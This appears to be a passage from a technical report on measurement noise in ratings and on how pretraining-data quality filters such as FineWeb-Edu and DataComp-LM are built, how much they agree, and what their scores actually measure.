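The schools also complicate the variance model. A preference for correct spelling is pattern noise on a panel drawn from all five schools, because only some readers have it, but it becomes a shared bias on a panel drawn from one school whose members all have it. Suppose all readers share 0.31 of the variance, and members of one school share another 0.10 among themselves. The average of very many readers from that school would then correlate at √(0.31/0.41) = 0.87 with the component that all readers share, and adding more readers from the same school could not raise the correlation above that.

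### How quickly averaging removes noise

The formula given earlier for the reliability of an average comes from Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published it independently in 1910. It follows from the variance model in a few steps. Let S be the variance of the shared component and N the variance of everything else in a single reading, again leaving out severity. The reliability of one reading is

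R = S / (S + N)

Now average the scores of k raters. Each score contains the same shared component, so S does not change. If the noise is independent from one rater to the next, the noise variances add up to kN in the sum of the scores. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves N/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

S / (S + N/k) = kS / (kS + N)

Setting the total variance of one reading to 1 makes S equal to R and N equal to 1 − R. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

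reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If one reader has a reliability of 0.31, as in the 1961 study, the average of three readers' ratings has a reliability of (3 × 0.31) / (1 + 2 × 0.31) = 0.57. Ten readers reach 0.82, and it takes about 20 to reach 0.90. The first few extra readers help most. Going from one to three raises reliability by 0.26, while going from ten to 20 raises it by only 0.08.

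The formula has done well in practice. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) examined a sample of 125 essays from an exam taken by about 80,000 people. The 145 readers had an average reliability of 0.41 for a single reading. From this, the formula predicts 0.58 for the sum of two readings, and the measured value was 0.577. Single-reading reliability was only 0.26 on the last day, which Coffman and colleagues attribute to readers relaxing as the end approached. If the essays varied in quality as much as on other days, a drop from 0.41 to 0.26 means that the noise roughly doubled.

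The derivation requires independent noise, which repeated scores from one rater don't have, because they all reflect that rater's taste. The variances in Sunkavalli's study imply a reliability of 0.72 for one score from one model. Averaging three scores from the same model would raise it to 0.77, but averaging one score from each of three models would raise it to 0.89 at about the same cost.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated scores of English learners' written requests to a professor to show how this can mislead researchers. Repeated scores from one model with one prompt had an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, which looks excellent. But the reliability of a single score was 0.74 when variation between models and between equally acceptable prompt wordings counted as error. Five runs of the same setup raised it only to 0.78, while one run on each of three models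 gave 0.87.

### What noise costs in selection

Selecting data means keeping the items with the highest scores. Some of those scores are high by luck, so low reliability makes the selected items worse than they look. How much worse depends on the correlation between a reading and the shared component, which is the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, this correlation is √0.34 = 0.58.

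If the shared component and the noise are both normally distributed and a developer keeps the top tenth of items, the selected items would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in the shared component with perfect readings. With one reading at a reliability of 0.34, they would average 0.58 × 1.75 = 1.02, and fewer than two in five would belong in the top tenth on the shared component. Averaging three readings raises the 1.02 to 1.37, and averaging ten raises it to 1.61.

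One noisy reading thus achieves well over half of what perfect readings would. When items are plentiful and readings are expensive, it may be better to read many items once than a few items several times. But all these figures concern the shared component, which includes any bias the raters have in common.

### When raters share a bias

Suppose that merit accounts for 0.20 of the variance in ratings, shared bias for 0.14, and pattern and occasion noise for the remaining 0.66. Raters share the first two components, which add up to 0.34, so these raters are as reliable as the average journal reviewer. The split between merit and bias is hypothetical. It can't be estimated from ratings alone, because a panel with 0.34 of merit and no shared bias would have the same reliability.

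One reading correlates at √0.20 = 0.45 with merit and at √0.14 = 0.37 with the bias. Averaging more readings shrinks the noise toward zero, leaving only the shared component. The average of very many readings correlates at √(0.20/0.34) = 0.77 with merit and at √(0.14/0.34) = 0.64 with the bias. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations the top tenth of items lies above the mean in merit and in bias.

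| Readings averaged | Reliability | Correlation with merit | Correlation with bias | Merit of the top tenth | Bias of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

Averaging strengthens selection on merit and on the bias by the same factor. The selected items get better, so averaging is still worthwhile for someone who cares only about their average merit. But averaging also removes noise, which had helped some of the items that the bias works against get selected. These are half of all items, and their share of the top tenth falls from about 24% after one reading to about 8% after very many.

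The example assumes that the parts of a rating are independent, but the feature that raters overvalue may be related to merit. Longer requests to a professor can be more polite, as Kishore notes, because explanations and apologies add words. Selecting for length would then also select for some politeness, and the bias would do less harm than in the table. If the overvalued feature tends to come with lower merit, the bias would do more harm. The example also assumes normal distributions, but only the figures for the selected items depend on this, not the correlations or the Spearman-Brown formula.

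Kishore simulated a shared bias of this kind, in which models rewarded length more than human raters did. Averaged over four prompts and three models, the model scores had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average, and they met the usual standards for replacing a human rater. Yet the models added 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5, relative to the human scores, for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation). The bias raised the measured reliability because it widened the score differences between responses in a way that was consistent across models. Kishore found it only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. That check requires a suspected bias to test for and a second set of raters who do not share it.

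Tasks with known answers show that real raters make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labeled about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, so a majority vote on those items would have been unanimous and wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. About half of the errors on the 51 items came from the models using the label "contradiction" too often.

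The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k raters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent raters that would give an equally accurate average is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which comes to 2.18 for these nine models. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Correlated errors don't always come from a common bias, because some items are hard for everyone. More raters of the same kind won't correct the errors in either case.

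Whether a bias is shared depends on the panel. If half of the raters overrate long texts and the other half underrate them by the same amount, their biases about length are pattern noise, and averaging removes them. Choosing raters with different biases can therefore remove errors that would remain if more raters with the same bias were added. But raters who seem different may still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten language models on 1,133 pairs of responses and found an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent raters. Using models from different families or changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

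## How quality filters are built, and how far their labels agree

Developers get the quality judgments used to train a filter in two main ways. Some collect documents they already consider good and train a classifier to find similar pages. Others have a language model grade a sample of pages and train a classifier to predict those grades.

### Learning from a reference set

A reference set is the collection of documents that developers use as examples of high quality when they train a filter. They label these documents 1, label a random sample of web pages 0, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives every other page a score between 0 and 1.

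Nobody has to judge an individual web page. If the two groups are the same size, an ideal classifier gives a page of type x the score

score(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + w(x))

where r(x) is the share of such pages in the reference set and w(x) is their share in the web sample. Suppose biographies make up 2% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web sample. A biography then scores 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If recipes make up 0.1% of the reference set and 1% of the web sample, a recipe scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09, even if it is an excellent recipe.

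The score therefore depends heavily on what the developers put in the reference set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these choices. The reference set for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText. OpenAI had built WebText from pages linked in posts on the forum Reddit with a score of at least 3, so a few votes could make a page an example of good writing. The developers of the Pile, an open dataset, looked for pages that resembled WebText, and those of RedPajama, another open dataset, looked for pages that resembled Wikipedia.

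By 2024, the examples of good text had begun to look more like a chatbot's answers. DataComp-LM, a project that compares ways of selecting training data, filtered pages with a simple and fast classifier called fastText. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025), the filter's examples of good text combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, with posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The DataComp-LM team kept the top 10% of pages, which left 3.6 trillion tokens.

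The cutoff for the top 10% was a score of about 0.018. Pages near the cutoff look far more like ordinary web pages than like the reference set, but they still resemble the reference set more than 90% of web pages do. The score is useful for ranking pages, but it is not the probability that a page is good.

Reference sets are still in use. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, used exam questions and collections of instructions and answers as good examples in many languages. For bad examples, they tried replacing a random sample of the web with pages that an earlier filter had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A random sample contains some good pages, and much of the rest is easy to recognize as junk, whereas the mid-ranked pages tended to be fluent but not very useful. This change improved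 the selection for French and Spanish.

### Copying a language model's grades

FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages from the company Hugging Face, is a well-documented example of the other method. The developers started with FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. They used the language model Llama 3 70B to grade 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.

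The rubric was additive, so the model considered one criterion at a time and added points. Penedo and colleagues found that this worked better than other formats they tried. They also instructed the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The grades therefore depend on the developers' idea of a useful page as well as on the model.

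Grading all of FineWeb with such a large model would have been very expensive, so the team trained a small one to imitate it. An existing program turned each page into a list of numbers that represent its content, and a linear regression learned to predict Llama's grade from those numbers. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the other 50,000. They then rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processor time, and the pages kept contained 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original text.

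At this threshold, the small model had an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. F1 combines precision (the share of pages the model kept that Llama had graded at least 3) and recall (the share of pages Llama had graded at least 3 that the model kept). Because the team treated Llama's grades as correct, the score measures how closely the small model matches Llama, not whether Llama's grades are right.

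The filter improved results on tests of knowledge. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 33% for models trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

The threshold of 3 was a compromise between these tests and others, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) later compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on a larger version of 5.4 trillion tokens, which has a threshold of 2. Both averaged 53.2 over ten tests, but the higher threshold gave a better score on difficult science questions (48.0 compared with 44.7) and a worse one on HellaSwag (70.7 compared with 75.4).

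In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used a different rubric to avoid selecting text that mainly prepares a model for exams. They had a version of Llama label 500,000 French and English documents as low, medium or high quality according to their accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. A language model judged the resulting models' text to be more fluent than that of comparable models, but the resulting models scored lower on standard tests.

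The Gaperon team's small classifier, trained to copy Llama's labels, matched them on 81% of 10,000 test documents. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.64 because many of the documents were labeled medium. Most mismatches were between neighboring labels, but Llama gave a lower label to about a quarter of the documents that the classifier labeled high, so the classifier adds its own errors to Llama's.

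### Newer pipelines

Some developers now combine the two methods. For *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built a reference set of good examples from 190,000 textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model and 10,000 web pages that a language model had graded 4 or higher. Their bad examples were 200,000 pages graded 2 or lower.

Reflection AI uses grades to compare possible filters. For its Beam model, the company began with 245 billion raw pages, removed exact duplicates, and sorted the remaining 97 billion into mathematics, code, other technical subjects, general English and other languages. A language-model judge then graded thousands of sampled pages in each group from 0 to 4, with separate instructions for each group. The team measured a filter's efficiency as

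efficiency = (average grade of the text kept − average grade before filtering) / share of text removed

If a filter removes 20% of the text and raises the average grade from 2.0 to 2.3, its efficiency is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

Separate filters matter because a rule that suits news articles may not suit code or equations. Reflection AI found that widely used rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text in its final mixture. But the efficiency formula scores a filter higher for removing pages the judge grades low, so a filter that removes a kind of page the judge undervalues will look efficient.

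### Whose judgment the filter copies

The Essential-Web project compared model labels with human ones. Essential AI labeled 23.6 billion web pages in 12 categories, including subject, type of page, reasoning depth, education level and technical correctness. The labels came from a small classifier that had learned from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

The company chose Qwen partly for its speed. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, was slower but agreed better with two reference models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with an average kappa of 0.80 compared with Qwen's 0.74. Qwen's agreement with the reference models varied by question, with a kappa of 0.88 for a page's broad subject and for its education level, 0.67 for its reasoning depth, and 0.52 for its technical correctness.

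To check whether models could stand in for people, Essential AI had six people label 1,150 documents by subject, type of page, reasoning depth and education level. Three people labeled one half, and the other three labeled the rest. The company then compared the people's labels with each other and with labels from two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

| Raters compared | Range of kappa | Average kappa |
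|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38–0.54 | 0.46 |
| A person and a model | 0.48–0.74 | 0.64 |
| The two models | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Each person agreed more with either model than with any other person. The kappas are averages over four categories, two of which, subject and type of page, are not about quality. The scoring was also lenient, because raters could give two labels per category and a single match counted as agreement. Agreement between people about quality alone may be lower than 0.46.

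Two compatible explanations are that the models are close to the human consensus and that the people's labels are noisier. We can treat the kappas as rough correlations and assume that people share a common view of each document, with each person adding independent errors. If two people correlate at 0.46, each of them correlates at √0.46 ≈ 0.68 with the average of very many people. A rater who always gave the consensus answer would therefore agree with individuals at about 0.68, much more than they agree with one another. The models' average of 0.64 is close to that limit.

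The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether the models share a bias that people don't. If the models' ratings differed from people's only in having less error, a person and a model should correlate at about √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.61. A large bias shared only by the models would push the correlation below that, because it would raise the models' agreement with each other but not with people. The actual average was slightly above 0.61, so it shows no sign of such a bias. The average could still hide one in a single category, such as reasoning depth.

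Neither calculation shows whether the human noise comes from mistakes or from stable differences in people's standards, because the kappas could be the same in both cases. Each person had to make about 2,300 judgments, some of them using a library classification, and may have made mistakes. If so, the models would be better labelers for this task. But the people may instead have had different, stable ideas about what counts as deep reasoning. A model near their average would then represent a compromise that perhaps none of them would accept. Having the same people label some of the documents again would help to distinguish these explanations.

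### How disagreement disappears

Most pipelines don't collect the data needed to detect disagreement among raters. In FineWeb-Edu, each of the 460,000 sampled pages has one grade from one model, so a page that readers disagree about can get the same grade as one they agree is average.

Training the small classifier also hides the labeler's inconsistency, because the regression can't predict small random differences in Llama's grades for similar pages and mostly averages them out. But if Llama consistently gives higher grades to a certain style, the regression can learn to do the same across the whole web. With no other raters to offset it, Llama's pattern noise becomes a bias of the whole dataset.

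The Gaperon team kept a little more information by recording the probability the model assigned to each label. These probabilities can show that a document was almost as likely to be labelled medium as high. They don't replace several raters, because the model can assign a high probability to one label for a page that people disagree about.

Comparing labelers can reveal preferences that are hard to see with only one. Su and colleagues had two other language models grade the same 460,000 pages for educational value, and trained a classifier of the same design on each set of grades. One classifier rated 9% of web text as high quality, and the other rated 14%. Language models trained on their selections scored 46.9 and 54.0 on a test of common-sense questions. Some of that gap may be chance variation between training runs, but the two filters clearly applied different standards.

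### When filters disagree with each other

Filters built by different methods can disagree far more. Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM filters on one snapshot of Common Crawl. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one filter selected, only 10.1% were selected by both. DataComp-LM's filter rejected 78% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter selected.

Some of this low overlap is expected, because each filter keeps only about a tenth of the web. In a larger sample, FineWeb-Edu's filter kept 8% of the text and DataComp-LM's kept 11%. If their choices were unrelated, about 5% of the text kept by either filter would be kept by both. The actual overlap was 10.1%, about twice that. Treating the 8% and 11% as shares of pages gives a kappa of roughly 0.10. The filters make the same decision on 84% of pages, mostly because both reject them. The average kappa for journal reviewers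 was 0.17, though figures from such different tasks are only loosely comparable.

The filters also favor different websites. When web domains were ranked by how many pages each filter selected from them, only 368 were in the top 1,000 for both filters. Dictionaries and encyclopedias ranked high for FineWeb-Edu's filter, while DataComp-LM's selected more from blogs, magazines and fan fiction.

The filters disagree because their developers gave them different examples and methods. Tiredness and mood can't explain the differences, because each filter always gives the same page the same score. Filters with more in common can agree closely. Turki and colleagues compared filters on French web pages. A filter trained on French and one trained only on Nordic languages, both given the same kind of good examples, had a rank correlation of 0.88. A filter trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives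 of French had a correlation of only 0.71 with the French one. Turki and colleagues suspect that closely related languages interfere with one another, but this filter also had a different reference set, which may explain the lower correlation.

Turki and colleagues hypothesized that quality is a measurable property of text and not a "subjective preference." The high correlation between the French and Nordic filters fits this hypothesis, but the researchers acknowledge that the filters may have learned to recognize formatting shared by the good examples across languages. Filters with the same reference set may agree on a standard that other people would reject.

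### Ways to combine filters

When filters disagree, developers can keep pages that any of several filters rates highly, or give each filter a weight and add up the scores. They can also divide the web into quality tiers and use the better tiers more often. Researchers have measured gains for versions of all three methods, but they used different tests and models, so the rows below can't be compared with one another.

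| Method | Compared with | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Union of three filters | DataComp-LM's filter alone | 59.4 vs. 58.4 |
| Learned weights for 25 scores | Best single score | 47.0 vs. 46.2 |
| Repeating the top tier eight times | Original mix of web text | 55.8 vs. 52.5 |

Su and colleagues created the union by combining DataComp-LM's filter with the two classifiers they had trained on new grades. Its main advantage is quantity: it rated 25% of the text as high quality, more than twice as much as DataComp-LM's filter did. The evidence that the text is also better is weak. The one-point gain depends on Social IQa, a three-choice test of social reasoning on which the model trained with DataComp-LM's filter scored 33.9, about chance. Without that test, DataComp-LM's filter would lead by about 0.4 points. Still, more than doubling the amount of usable text without a clear loss of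 quality is valuable, because a model learns less from repeated pages.

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose weights for combining 25 scores for each document. The scores included word counts, similarity to Wikipedia, FineWeb-Edu's educational value, and four new ratings (professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness). The researchers drew a random set of weights, selected the documents with the highest weighted total, trained a tiny language model on them, and measured how well it predicted a separate set of texts. After doing this 256 times, they fitted a regression to predict the result from the weights, and used it to find the weights with the best predicted result.

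Models trained on documents selected with the learned weights averaged 47.0 on a set of standard tests, compared with 43.8 for random selection. Selecting by the educational value score alone achieved most of that gain, averaging 46.2, while weighting all 25 scores equally gave 44.7. The average of a word count and a rating of reasoning has no clear meaning because they measure different things, and Zhuang and colleagues note that the scores were also distributed very differently.

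A score for writing style received a learned weight of only 0.05%, but selecting documents by that score alone beat random selection by two points. The style score probably added little that the other scores did not already cover, so the weights should not be read as ranking what matters in writing. The weights also depend on the texts that the tiny models had to predict. Someone still has to choose those texts, and that choice determines what counts as quality.

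The method still helped larger models, raising the average by 1.7 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points at 7.2 billion, compared with random selection. Zhuang and colleagues did not compare it with the best single score at those sizes, so these results don't show how much the weighting contributed.

Other combinations set different standards for different kinds of pages. For GneissWeb, Emami Gohari and colleagues combined two classifiers with measures such as readability, and adjusted the readability threshold for each subject because good pages about science or medicine are often harder to read. They kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and raised the average score on 11 tests by 2.7 points, a gain that includes the effect of removing repeated passages. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, adding labels for subject, page type and reasoning to DataComp-LM's filter raised scores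 on science and engineering questions from 27.7% to 34.5%. Developers can write such rules themselves instead of accepting a single definition of quality.

Tiers avoid the sharp distinction between a page just above a threshold and one just below it. Su and colleagues ranked all pages with each of three classifiers and divided each ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. Each page then received the highest of its three group numbers. To test whether these numbers reflected how useful the pages were for training, the team continued training a partly trained model with extra text from one group at a time.

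Text from group 19 helped far more than text from any other group. Groups 12 to 18, which held 58% of the text, hardly differed in how much they helped. Within that range, a somewhat higher score did not mean noticeably more useful text, so any threshold there would have been arbitrary. The team merged the 20 groups into five tiers. They then trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, taking web text from the top three tiers for the first 9 trillion and from only the top tier for the rest.

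That model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size that also trained on 15 trillion tokens. But their training data differed in many other ways, including the use of synthetic text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tiers. The test in which the team repeated the top tier eight times comes closer to isolating it. That test shows that using good pages more often is better than using the web as it is, but it does not show that tiers are better than a well-chosen threshold.

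The practical argument for tiers is that long training runs need a lot of text. A filter that keeps a tenth of the web may leave so little that a model has to train on each page many times. Su and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit of repetition shrinks after about four passes. Reflection AI trained its model on its English web text about 1.5 times on average, and Olmo 3's developers also repeated some documents according to their quality.

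Tiers reduce the harm from a wrong score, since a page in a lower tier may still appear in training. But they can hide disagreement between classifiers. In Su and colleagues' system, a page that one classifier ranks in its top 5% goes into the same tier as a page that all three rank there, even if the other two give the first page very low scores.

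## What a filter's score measures

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple, 2026) showed that a filter built from a reference set of good documents scores a page highly partly for resembling those documents and partly for being unlike the rest of the web. Developers who build such filters usually assume that the score measures only the resemblance. The paper also showed that strict filtering can produce a selection that is less like the reference set than unfiltered web text is.

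### Why being unlike the web raises a page's score

The formula given earlier for an ideal classifier's score comes from counting labels. Let r(x) and w(x) again be the shares of pages of type x in the reference set and the web sample. If each group contains n documents, the classifier sees n × r(x) pages of this type with the label 1 and n × w(x) with the label 0. The most accurate score is the fraction labeled 1:

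score(x) = n r(x) / (n r(x) + n w(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + w(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by w(x) gives

score(x) = t / (t + 1), where t = r(x) / w(x)

The score rises with the ratio t, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by t. Doubling a type's share of the reference set has the same effect on its rank as halving its share of the web. Using groups of unequal size would change the scores but not the order.

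For example, if news reports make up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web, their ratio is 1 and their score is 0.5. If mathematical proofs make up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, their ratio is 10 and their score is 0.91. The filter ranks proofs far above news reports, even though news reports are 100 times as common among the documents the developers chose as good.

Any difference between the two groups can affect the ratio, including differences unrelated to merit. One of Apple's reference sets was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by language models. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the team also used shorter web pages as the examples labeled 0.

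### Better test scores, worse fit

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large collection of web text with several reference sets, kept different fractions of it, and trained a model with 350 million parameters on each selection. They tested the models on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC school science test. Accuracy generally rose as the selection became stricter, except that with a reference set of mathematical web pages it fell again at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text was too specialized.

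The team also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set itself, which should have improved too if filtering worked by finding similar pages. But for every reference set except ARC-Easy's own questions, prediction improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, some strict selections gave worse predictions than no filtering.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only three types of page, with ratios of 8 for textbook pages, 1.2 for ordinary prose and 0.1 for junk. The last column shows the share of pages someone would have to replace to match the reference set's mix.

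| | Textbook pages | Ordinary prose | Junk | Pages to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 40% | 55% | 5% | – |
| Whole web | 5% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Top half of the web | 10% | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Top 5% of the web | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Removing junk makes the selection more like the reference set. But the reference set is mostly ordinary prose, so removing ordinary prose too makes the selection less like it than the unfiltered web was.

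In effect, the filter also selects within the reference set. If it keeps a fraction k of the web, each type of page above the threshold makes up w(x)/k of the selection, which equals r(x)/(kt) because w(x) = r(x)/t. The selection is therefore a reweighted reference set without the types whose ratio t is below the threshold.

To check this, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by filter score. Models trained on more strictly selected data were steadily better at predicting the top group and sharply worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the most useful for ARC-Easy, the science test. Further training on it improved a larger model's score, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

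Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this hidden selection helps, because reference documents that resemble ordinary web text are probably worse than the rest. That is plausible if the reference set contains some junk. But a clear explanation in everyday language may also resemble ordinary web text, and the main evidence that the top group is better is its closeness to test questions.

When a method designed to imitate the reference set was given OpenOrca as its target, its models predicted OpenOrca better than the filter's models did but scored worse on the science test. When the target was the test's own questions, imitation worked better than filtering. Imitating a reference set closely seems to help most when the set closely matches the test.

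The team also claims that filtered text can be better than an unlimited supply of reference text. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web, treated that selection as a new reference set, and filtered the web again to get a top 1%. A model trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the new reference set. The ratio can't explain this gain, because every page in the new reference set has the same ratio, 1/0.20 = 5, so an ideal classifier could not rank one above another. The real classifier probably gave higher scores to pages further from its dividing line. If so, the result may show only that stricter selection raises test scores, as the first experiment had found.

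### A test of quality that the filter failed

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a definition of quality that doesn't depend on a reference set. Dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. With perfect training this would hardly ever happen, since the best training data for predicting one kind of text is text of the same kind. When it does, A must be easier to learn from than B.

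They first tried the definition on text whose quality they could control, by scrambling the words in some documents. Models trained on data with fewer scrambled documents mostly did better, even when tested on data with more of them. The main exception was models trained on no scrambled documents, perhaps because they had never seen one.

Filter scores from OpenOrca showed no such order. When the team split web pages into separate bands by score, models trained on pages with average scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that 5% did. The average bands may have been more varied. The researchers conclude that the score mainly measures how well text suits the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

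A filter can fail this demanding test and still be useful. The test measures whether the selected data helps a model predict other web text, which may not matter to a developer who wants correct answers to science questions. But failing it is evidence against treating the score as a general measure of quality, where a higher score is always better.

### The same pages in the style of Wikipedia

Filters that copy a language model's grades have no reference set, so the ratio does not describe them. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) studied such filters by having a language model rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's filter and the two similar filters that Su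 and colleagues had trained on other models' grades.

| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose past the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| Trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, not 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text. The mean rose by 0.3 points, but even a small rise can change whether the filter keeps a page near the threshold.

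A page about a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52 originally and 2.76 after the language model rewrote it as an article with a heading and an impersonal narrator. FineWeb-Edu's developers rounded scores before applying their threshold of 3, so the rewritten page would have passed. A lesson on binary code that already scored 4.17 hardly changed.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used FineWeb-Edu's filter to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average than the originals in all 26. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals. Science pages were among the highest-scoring, as expected of a filter for educational value, so the score reflects subject matter as well as style.

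A higher score for a rewritten page isn't always a mistake. The grading instructions that Llama followed for FineWeb-Edu reward coherence and a clear, consistent style. A model may also learn more from a well-organized page, which is why Nemotron-CC includes rewritten versions of some of its low-scoring text. But the tea page contained no new information after rewriting. The filter combines the quality of a page's content and its writing into one score, so anyone who wants to get text into a training set can raise the score by improving only the writing.

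To find out whether the problem began with the language model's grades, the researchers had master's students rate 100 documents under the same instructions. Three students independently rated each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a newer version of Llama.

This gap is hard to interpret. The researchers took the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting and sampled them so that each of the model's grades was equally common. Since most web pages get low grades, this sample has unusually many high grades, and some of those will be high by chance. New raters would give the documents with those chance high grades lower scores even if they were no stricter than the model. The paper also doesn't report how closely the three raters agreed, so it is unclear how reliable the human average is. If the model is more lenient by a constant 0.77 points, the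 ranking of pages is unaffected, but a threshold of 3 admits pages that people would score a little above 2.

### Judging a filter by the model it produces

Developers can reply to these findings, with good reason, that a filter is meant to produce a better model, so the way to judge it is to train a model on the text it selects and test that model. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether people would agree about the documents or admire them.

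In DataComp-LM, participants choose the training data, train a model with a fixed recipe, and compare results on 53 tasks. DataComp-LM also compared filters with human ratings of documents and concluded that such ratings had only limited value for finding good training text.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, another Apple team (Mizrahi et al., 2025) selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. They ranked a sample of 10 million pages by similarity to each question and kept each page's best rank. They then trained a classifier to recognize the top tenth, so that it could score the rest of the web.

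A simple classifier reproduced these labels less accurately than a small language model did (75.4% compared with 82.4%). Yet training on the data the classifier selected gave a slightly higher average on ten standard benchmarks (62.2 compared with 61.6). That difference may be due to chance, but reproducing the labels more accurately did not improve the average.

Filters can also choose different pages and produce equally good models. One of the team's selections overlapped with that of DataComp-LM's filter on only 32% of the top pages, and the models trained on the two had nearly identical scores. Two of the team's selections overlapped on 47% and produced models with different strengths. There may be many good selections of web text, which would make the low overlap between filters less worrying.

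Filtering can greatly reduce the amount of data needed for training. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) notes that training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu gave results comparable to training on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that training on DataComp-LM's filtered data for up to ten passes worked better than training for one pass on the ten-times-larger dataset it came from. This held for models from 1 to 12.6 billion parameters, provided the researchers adjusted the training settings for repetition.

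The defense is more than an excuse, because a filter can also fail this kind of test. *FineVision* (2025), which introduced a dataset of images with text, used a model to grade the examples on four aspects of quality. Removing low-scoring examples generally did not improve the models trained on the rest, so the paper concluded that these scores were not good filters.

### Which tests define success

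The defense replaces disagreement about documents with a choice of benchmarks, which also requires judgment. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that developers usually try a filter, look at the benchmark scores and adjust it, so every filter ends up with a target even if nobody states one. In their experiment, they made the target explicit by selecting text to match either ten standard benchmarks or 39 others, then trained models with 7 billion parameters on each selection.

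| Training text | Average on the 10 standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Selected to match the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Selected to match the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DataComp-LM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model that did best on the standard benchmarks did worst on the others. Mizrahi and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

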